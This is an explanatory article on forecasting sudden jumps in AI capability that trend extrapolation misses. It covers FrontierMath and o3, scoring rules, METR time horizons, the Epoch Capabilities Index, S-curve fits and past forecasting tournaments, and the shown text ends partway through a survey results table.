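# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability that trend-based forecasts miss

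## What is a capability forecast, and what counts as a jump?

A capability forecast is an estimate of how well AI systems will perform a task by a given date. Most forecasters use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and extending it. This works while progress follows the curve, but fails when a new method, or a large increase in computing power and data (scaling), raises performance far above the curve in a short time. Whether forecasters should allow for such jumps in advance is an open question, and a case from December 2024 shows why it is hard to answer.

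FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The website AI Digest was running a public survey on what the best AI score would be at the end of 2025 when OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed a score of about 25%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had released the problems only weeks earlier, and the best AI systems had solved 2% of them. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, by the survey's organisers (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), lists o3's score as 24%, their best guess given uncertainty over the cost of the run, and marks it as unconfirmed. Both figures were above the median forecast made before the announcement, which was for a date still a year away.

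People who answered after o3 was announced overestimated the best score at the end of 2025, which was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. (Epoch AI writes "30%", but this must mean percentage points, since a score of 24% was enough to beat the earlier median.) The median of all responses was 40%, almost exactly right, but it combines forecasts made before and after the announcement, so it doesn't prove that respondents foresaw o3.

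### What forecasters predict, and in what form

The FrontierMath question was about a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right. Such a score cannot go above 100%, so forecasters also use measures that can keep rising for longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.67, with a 90% interval from 140.92 to 143.72.

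Other forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. Respondents to the same survey gave a median probability of 65% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' autonomy from "low" to "medium" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. A parallel question about persuasion could not be settled, because it depended on OpenAI's rating in a category that the company dropped from its framework in April.

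A forecast of an event is a probability, and a full forecast of a quantity is a probability distribution. People usually publish a summary of that distribution, such as the median, which the outcome is equally likely to land above or below, or an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome four times in five. The choice of summary matters a lot for jumps. A forecaster who gives an enormous leap a 10% chance can have nearly the same median as one who gives it no chance, because their forecasts differ only in the upper tail.

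A consensus forecast is the median or average of several forecasts, which may come from statistical models, a panel of people, or AI forecasters (language models asked for probabilities). When statistical models agree, it is often because their builders fitted similar curves to the same data. Agreement within any of these groups is weaker evidence than it looks if the members all share one source of error.

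### Calibration, sharpness and scores

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines calibration for weather forecasts, and the same definition applies to capability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time, so her 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time. In the AI Digest survey, 76.5% of the 80% intervals for FrontierMath contained the outcome. That is close to 80%, but all 132 intervals were for the same outcome, so the result is much weaker evidence of calibration than 132 forecasts of separate outcomes would be.

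Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend that forecasters be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated, and they use a simulation to show why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster sees μ and states the right distribution. Another ignores μ and states the long-run distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. The usual calibration check is whether the outcomes' percentiles in the stated distributions spread evenly between 0 and 100. Both forecasters pass it, even though the second gives no information specific to any round. In the same way, a forecaster who repeated the long-run frequency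 of AI jumps every quarter could be perfectly calibrated and never warn of a particular jump.

Scoring rules put calibration and sharpness into one number. Suppose that a forecaster states the distribution *P*, the outcome is *y*, and she receives the penalty *S(P, y)*. The rule is proper if, whatever she really believes (call it *Q*), she expects the smallest penalty from stating *Q*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as

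$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

where the second argument is now the distribution from which the outcome comes, and *S* is the average penalty. If only the honest report reaches the minimum, the rule is strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this condition. One sets the penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the jump happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that a jump has a 10% chance, and who reports *r*, expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − *r*) + 0.9*r* = 0.1 + 0.8*r*. This is lowest when *r* is zero, so forecasters would learn to report a zero probability for every unlikely event.

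The two rules that matter most for yes-or-no questions are both strictly proper:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = -\ln p(y)$$

Here *p* is the probability of "yes", *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *p(y)* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores, though some authors leave out the minus sign in the log score, which makes higher better. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

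Now suppose that two people forecast whether a jump will occur in the next quarter. One says 1% and the other says 10%.

| Stated chance of a jump | Brier, jump occurs | Log, jump occurs | Brier, no jump | Log, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a jump each quarter scores slightly worse than one who says 1% in quarters without a jump, but may make up the loss when a jump comes. In the long run, she comes out ahead on the log score if jumps occur in more than about 4% of quarters, and on the Brier score if they occur in more than 5.5%. So if the true rate is 5%, the 10% forecaster does better on the log score and the 1% forecaster does better on the Brier score, however much data is collected. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect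 forecasters differently even with infinite data.

The Brier and log scores differ more as the probability given to an event that happens approaches zero. If a forecaster gives a jump zero probability and it happens, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but her log score is infinite. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) lists this infinite penalty as a drawback in a system for training forecasters. For rare and important events, it could equally be considered the log score's main advantage.

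For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the usual extension of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score. It is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most *x*", added up over every value of *x*. If the forecast is a single number with no spread, the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

### Four things that people call jumps

In the strict sense, a jump is a gain in capability over a short time that is far larger than the earlier trend implied. It doesn't necessarily change the rate of progress afterwards. If the old rate resumes, a forecaster can extrapolate from the new level at that rate and still predict reasonably well.

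A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress on the ECI at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. A forecast that extended the old trend would be about 14 points too low after two years, even if no single model looked surprising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, but dates it to October 2024. Both breaks roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. However, the first of these models came out in September 2024, months after the estimated break in the ECI, so the break dates are best treated as approximate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also cautions that its method looks for one breakpoint, while real accelerations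 may be more gradual.

When a surprisingly high result first appears, nobody can tell whether it is a jump or the start of a trend break. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden progress across the history of technology, generally recognises a faster trend only at its third data point (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). That is sensible for studying history, but a forecaster working as events unfold has to assign some probability to each possibility before the third point arrives.

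Some capabilities appear where scores had been near zero, and o3's result on FrontierMath is at least partly an example. A score of two percent on a few hundred problems means only a handful were solved, which gives little idea of how close the models were to solving the next fifty. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats the first move from zero to a positive number separately, because its measure would count any such move as infinitely many years of progress.

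Finally, sometimes the measurement changes. The 25% for o3 came from OpenAI's own evaluation. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the released model in April 2025. Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 is about 18.7%. The gain over the earlier 2% was therefore about 8, 17 or 23 points, depending on who ran the test and how. OpenAI described o3 as "tuned for speed", so some of the gap may come from the model rather than the test. The number of attempts matters too. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, Binksmith and colleagues declined to count o3's reported 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts and their question allowed only one.

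Even the problems in a benchmark can change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores from before and after the update come from different versions of the test, so plotting them as one trend could show a jump even if no AI system had improved.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. In symbols, if the last record was $x_0$ at time $t_0$, the new one is $x_1$ at time $t_1$, and the earlier rate of progress was *r* per year, then

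$$\text{size in years} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

In an example from AI Impacts, the record is 600 units, progress has been 2 units a year, and a new record of 800 units comes five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred. It is also "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

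Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate allows comparisons between things as different as ships and chess programs, but it requires an earlier trend with at least two data points. FrontierMath was weeks old when OpenAI announced o3, and the models that Epoch AI had tested all scored 1% or 2%. There was no earlier slope to divide by, so the o3 result that opened this discussion can't be measured in years.

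The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. If they had been following a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster, AI Impacts estimates that it was 11 or 13 years ahead.

The ten-year threshold is very demanding in a field that moves as fast as AI. If a quantity doubles every year, ten years of progress at once means a thousandfold gain. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the current era of AI, does not reach ten years on AI Impacts' measure. In computer chess, the group found a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. An AI system that arrived eighteen months early could wreck a company's or a government's plans and still fall far short of the threshold.

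Months are a more useful unit here, but the same gain can be a noticeable jump or almost none, depending on which earlier trend the forecaster assumes. In figures from Epoch AI, o1-mini scored 136.64 on the ECI in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.67 a little over three months later. At 8 points a year, that gain is nine months of progress, so o1 came about six months early. At 15 points a year, it came less than two months early. The scores are also uncertain, with 90% intervals three to five points wide. Forecasters therefore have to fix the measure, the earlier trend and the threshold for a jump in advance.

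A forecaster who does all that still has to decide whether to give outcomes far above the trend more probability than the consensus does. The extra probability is her allowance for jumps. If she makes one, she has to consider how much it worsens her calibration, since an allowance that is too large will make her overestimate progress, as the people who answered after o3 did. It is also hard to find out whether the allowance helped. If jumps occur in one quarter out of twenty, the average wait for one is five years, and a single jump is very little evidence for telling a good allowance from a lucky one.

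## How do trend-based forecasts work, and why do they agree?

Most people who extrapolate AI capability reduce each model's test results to one number, then extend a curve through those numbers. They differ in how they calculate the number and which curve they use.

### METR's straight line

METR's original 2025 study of time horizons used 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from small steps in a programmer's day to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes the method as two fits, one after the other.

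The first fit gives each model a time horizon. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of completing it is

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}.$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

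The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of these horizons:

$$\log h=\beta_0+\beta_1 d,$$

where *d* is the model's release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon grows by the same percentage every year, and the doubling time is (log 2)/β₁. In the original study, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the log horizons of the leading models, and the doubling time was about seven months.

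The doubling time depends heavily on the trend line's starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gives a different doubling time for each of three starting dates. It also estimates the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Extending the trend for a year from that model at each of the three rates gives very different forecasts.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
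|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 92 hours |

For the last row, a year contains 365/89 ≈ 4.1 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 17. The forecast is then more than two working weeks, compared with about half a week for the first row. All three rows use the same tasks and the same kind of curve. Choosing the last row over the first means betting that the faster progress since 2024 is a lasting change in the trend rather than a fluctuation that will average out.

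In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, the forecasts in the first and last rows would fall to about 16 and 73 hours. The correction would also flatten the recent trend a little, but the choice of starting date would still affect the forecasts far more.

METR's newer figures are higher than any of these lines would have suggested. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR evaluated it in March, about four months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. By then, the slowest line in the table would have reached about 8 hours and the fastest about 14. But one model is weak evidence, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

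### Epoch's single capability score

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes the method behind its Capabilities Index, which avoids this problem. The method resembles comparing students who sat different exams, which is possible as long as enough of them sat more than one. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and every model has scores on at least four benchmarks.

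The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ reflects how much the difficulty varies between the benchmark's tasks. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope ($\alpha_b$) of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The index itself uses different units.

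Although this first step does not use release dates, the capability of the leading models rises in a roughly straight line when Epoch AI plots it against time. The rise is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line by three years gives a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028.

Few people have any feel for what a capability of 4.4 means, so Epoch AI converts it into a time horizon. It takes models that METR has also tested and fits the relation

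$$h=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58),$$

with *h* in minutes. The forecast for October 2028 becomes 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Because the conversion is exponential, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in the time horizon. Three years of growth is 1.65 units in the study's text but 1.8 in a figure caption, and that 0.15-unit gap multiplies the time horizon by about 1.7.

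### Forecasting from computing power

Other forecasters start from a cause of progress, usually the amount of computation ("compute") that developers use to train a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for the research organisation RAND. It estimates that training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured across models of many sizes, then link compute to performance. Each doubling of compute reduces the model's prediction error by a consistent fraction.

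A forecaster can therefore project compute first, use it to predict a model's prediction error, and then estimate the task score that goes with that error. The last step is the weakest, because the relation between prediction error and useful ability is unclear. However, the method has an advantage over a plain time trend. If developers announce that they will spend ten times more on a training run, the forecaster can raise her forecast before any results appear.

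The public data needed to forecast the best models' capabilities from compute are disappearing. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* but ended up auditing the evidence instead. Of the 62 AI systems in his sample, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR. Developers keep the weights of 27 systems private, and 19 of those have no public compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The other 35 have published weights and compute estimates, but none has a METR time horizon. Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, which improved over the same years.

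### Does the curve level off?

An S-curve grows exponentially at first, slows after an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. METR fitted one in its original study and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Two fits of the same kind of curve can disagree this much because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Write the S-curve as $\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)$, where γ is the ceiling. Long before the inflection point, it is approximately

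$$\gamma e^{\delta_2}\,e^{\delta_1 d},$$

which is a plain exponential. The ceiling appears only in the product $\gamma e^{\delta_2}$, so a high ceiling far away and a low one nearby fit equally well. The estimate has to come from the last few models.

The choice of error measure matters too. METR fits an exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fit an S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon was so short that almost any curve is within a minute of it, so the fit depends mostly on recent models. On this measure the S-curve has an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, since they chose their curve to minimise this error and METR didn't. Both figures also measure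 how well the curves match the data used to fit them, so they don't test the forecasts.

Later results count against the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection, and its horizon in METR's January 2026 table is 214 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about seven hours. This figure is approximate because the S-curve comes from METR's older tasks. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than twice that ceiling.

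Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting for forecasting jumps. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the extra training that produces reasoning models, each with its own S-curve. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026.

They also prove a result about what happens when several S-curves multiply. Suppose that *k* technologies have inflection points spaced evenly at intervals of α. Between the first and the last, the product is roughly

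$$f(x)\approx\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2\right).$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of *k* − *x*/α. The growth rate drops by one unit each time a technology passes its inflection point, until it falls to zero. This simplified version doesn't match recent history well, because its growth can only slow down, while METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. The version fitted to the data avoids this problem by applying the reasoning term only to models trained to reason.

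The two-technology forecast stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens. The Claude Mythos Preview result was above both the two-technology forecast and METR's long-run line, so it doesn't favour either forecast of what comes next. METR's current tasks probably can't show which is right either, because the forecasts diverge at about the point where METR's measurements stop being reliable.

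Both sides of the plateau debate could accept Ge and colleagues' point that a long exponential may be a series of separate breakthroughs, each taking over as the last one fades. If so, extending the trend means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving at about the usual rate. A trend forecast therefore already includes some allowance for new methods, and a forecaster who adds her own should count only jumps larger or more frequent than those that produced the trend.

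### What the error band leaves out

Forecasters usually draw a band around an extended line. For a straight line through *n* models, the standard formula for the variance of a new result at date *d* is

$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(d-\bar d)^2}{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ measures how far past results scatter around the line and $\bar d$ is their average date. The first term is the scatter of the new result itself. The other two reflect uncertainty about the line's height and slope, and the last one makes the band widen as the forecast moves further from the data.

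Every part of this formula depends on the trend being linear and staying linear. Epoch AI's forecast for October 2028 has a published interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, which spans a factor of about 11.5. Nearly all of that range seems to come from uncertainty about the slope. The interval for the slope (0.45 to 0.67 units a year) produces a difference of 0.66 units over three years, which the conversion formula turns into a factor of about 11. The published interval doesn't account for the possibility that progress stops being linear, or that the relation between capability and time horizon changes.

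Trend-based forecasts leave out changes in the cause of progress, and this omission matters most for jumps. If progress came mainly from larger training runs until 2024 and from reasoning after that, the scatter around the earlier trend line is a poor guide to errors around the later one. Sarma and colleagues point out that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus because it assumes continuity.

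The band also doesn't account for changes in the test. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both its original tasks and its revised ones. Each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio is right, a seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would be less than six months on the new ones for the same models. Seven models are too few to be confident about the size of this effect, but a forecaster who joined the old and new results into one series could mistake part of it for faster progress.

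### Why the forecasts agree

Long-range forecasts of AI progress differ. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In early 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 for its own, less demanding definition of general AI. People who extend the same published trends agree more closely about the next year or two.

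Trend-based forecasts may agree because the trend is real and everyone can see it. Sarma and colleagues rely on this explanation when they describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and treat their shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because of that independence. But elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. They also note that only a few people have built compute-based models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Their warning about correlated errors seems closer to the truth than their description of the methods as independent.

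Of the reasons trend-based forecasts agree, shared data is the easiest to document. Costa collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, most of them benchmark results, and traced 52 of them (73%) to METR's time-horizon programme. He measured the concentration of sources in the standard way, by summing the squares of their shares, and got 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, which means the 16 sources in the collection are about as concentrated as 1.85 equally large ones would be.

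These figures come from a sample that Costa chose partly to study the link between compute and capability, and a different sample could give METR less weight. His paper is also a single-author preprint. But the methods in this section also depend on METR's measurements. Ge and colleagues use them to dispute METR's own conclusion, and Epoch AI needs them to express its capability forecast as a time horizon. If METR's tasks overstate progress, perhaps because they are tidier than real work, all of these forecasts will be too high.

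METR and Epoch AI also make the same assumption about the shape of the trend. METR assumes that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line. Epoch AI assumes that capability rises in a straight line and converts it into a time horizon with an exponential, which implies that the logarithm of the horizon also rises in a straight line. When the two teams reach similar forecasts this way, they have not made independent guesses about the future.

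People who forecast by judgement can also anchor on a published trend, taking it as a starting point and adjusting too little. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often moved rapidly to earlier dates after major model releases. This is reasonable, but it means that many forecasters change their minds at the same time and for the same reason. A published trend can even become a target. Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, later called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. In that case, agreement among forecasters helped make the forecast accurate.

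Finally, a consensus forecast hides disagreement. Suppose three forecasters each choose one row of the METR table and expect 19, 37 and 92 hours. The median is 37, and it stays at 37 even if the third forecaster becomes convinced that a jump is coming and raises her forecast to 500 hours. This stability is often useful because extreme forecasts are often wrong, but anyone who sees only the median cannot know whether the group considered a jump and rejected it or never thought of one.

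### What AI forecasters add

Language models could in principle provide a more independent view, since a researcher can ask many of them the same question without showing them each other's answers. The best evidence on how they forecast scientific progress comes from CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the questions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*.

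For advances made after their training data ended, the models were good at picking which of four methods would succeed, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time. The models were poor at judging whether an advance would happen at all. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 53%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The way the questions were written may partly explain this low accuracy. The researchers created false claims by having a language model alter true ones, for example by adding a condition that the original study did not meet, and such a small change is hard for anyone to anticipate.

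When Wu and colleagues asked for dates, all six models' answers were too late on average, with median errors ranging from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. The study's design exaggerates the models' tendency to underestimate progress, because the questions cover only advances that had already happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so for advances after that cutoff, every correct date fell within about seven months of it. A sensible forecaster who thought an advance would take anywhere from a few months to three years would look late on these questions, because the set leaves out similar advances that are still to come.

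A smaller exercise avoids this problem, since nobody knew the answers when the researchers asked. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the six models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than all six had predicted. The models all made the error that matters here, underestimating the pace of progress, but this was only one question about a gain of less than four points.

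The same exercise asked for the best scores on two other benchmarks at later dates. The table shows the range of the six forecasts.

| Benchmark | Best score, April 2026 | Forecasts for October 2026 | Forecasts for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 96.2–97.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 56.8% | 59–68% | 62–74% |

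The close agreement on GPQA Diamond means little, because only 5.4 points were left to gain. Humanity's Last Exam left far more room, and the predicted gain there by October 2026 ranged from about 2 points to 11. But three of the six models, from three different companies, predicted exactly 62%, and a fourth predicted 63%. No model predicted that the record would reach 75% within eighteen months. Some forecasts were also incoherent. DeepSeek R1 predicted that the best score would fall from 64% in April 2027 to 62% six months later, which is impossible for a record.

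Averaging several AI forecasters would help if their errors cancelled out. On the yes-or-no questions in CUSP, the errors might partly cancel, since GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes" and most of the others towards "no". On dates, all six models erred late, so their average would be late too. Their predicted dates also clustered around a few points in time, and other models of the same kind would probably show the same pattern.

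In the one available comparison, which covered 100 AI-related advances, human participants correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Both had the same background material. However, the participants answered after many of the events had taken place, and the researchers relied on them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also among the oldest models in the study, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

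None of this directly tests whether AI forecasters miss jumps. CUSP does not sort its advances by how far they departed from an earlier trend, so its results cannot show whether a model is late on all advances or mainly on surprising ones. ForecastBench, another test of AI forecasting, is even less relevant because, according to Wu and colleagues, it mostly covers general world events. No published study appears to compare AI forecasts of surprising advances with AI forecasts of advances that followed a trend. Until one does, agreement among AI forecasters is poor evidence that a jump is unlikely.

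## Where has the consensus been wrong, and where right?

Forecasts of AI progress can be too low for two reasons, which call for opposite corrections. Sometimes the forecaster predicted less than the past trend implied, perhaps because the test looked hard, and should move closer to the trend. At other times the trend itself was too low, and a forecaster who followed it should give more probability to results above it.

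### Tests of mathematics and language, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Two questions concerned MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The best AI score on MATH was then about 7%, and GPT-3 had scored about 44% on MMLU. The consensus forecast for the end of June 2022 was about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were just over 50% and just over 67%.

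The forecasters predicted a large gain on MATH, to 13%, almost double the existing score. They had no earlier trend to extrapolate because the benchmark was about five months old, and the same was true of FrontierMath three years later. Only a forecast with a lot of probability far above its median could have scored well.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

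| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the average log score is about 2.6 for the superforecasters and 1.6 for the experts. On a geometric average, the experts gave the outcomes nearly three times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four results came from faster progress in one technology, large language models, so they are closer to one forecasting miss than to four independent ones. The olympiad result also settled a question on which the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published different probabilities.

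On MATH, people seem to have forecast below the trend. The best score had risen from about 7% to 50% by the summer of the tournament, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% before the end of 2023. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but forecasters who gave what followed a 9% or 21% chance had apparently treated the jump as a one-off. For the olympiad, there was no series of scores to extend in 2022.

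FRI also compared its participants with two mechanical methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either method. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The comparison covers all 38 questions, including many about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen. It supports checking one's judgement against a trend, but it doesn't show that trend extrapolation would have predicted the AI surprises.

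The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general, and raising every technology forecast would have made these worse.

Forecasts about AI itself show a similar split. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of AI questions on Metaculus, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the site's combined forecast on each question at closing time. He found no bias across all the questions, because the outcomes were spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecast distributions. But the forecasts were too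 low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. These errors offset each other when the questions were pooled, so a forecaster can pass the usual calibration test while being consistently too high or too low on the quantity she cares most about.

The tournament's forecasts weren't very good in other respects either. They averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's version of the log score, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many outcomes would fall in the second range as in the first.

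Prieto doubts that some of the overestimated quantities matter for AI progress. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. He also didn't compare the forecasts with a mechanical trend, so his data can't separate the two kinds of low forecast. An earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions, 34 of which had answers, showed no bias.

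### The AI Digest survey in full

The AI Digest survey is the best record for sorting misses, because its organisers published the starting scores and many respondents explained their reasoning. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of the questions. Epoch AI describes most of them as junior. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so respondents were probably more bullish than most experts, let alone the public.

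| Quantity, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
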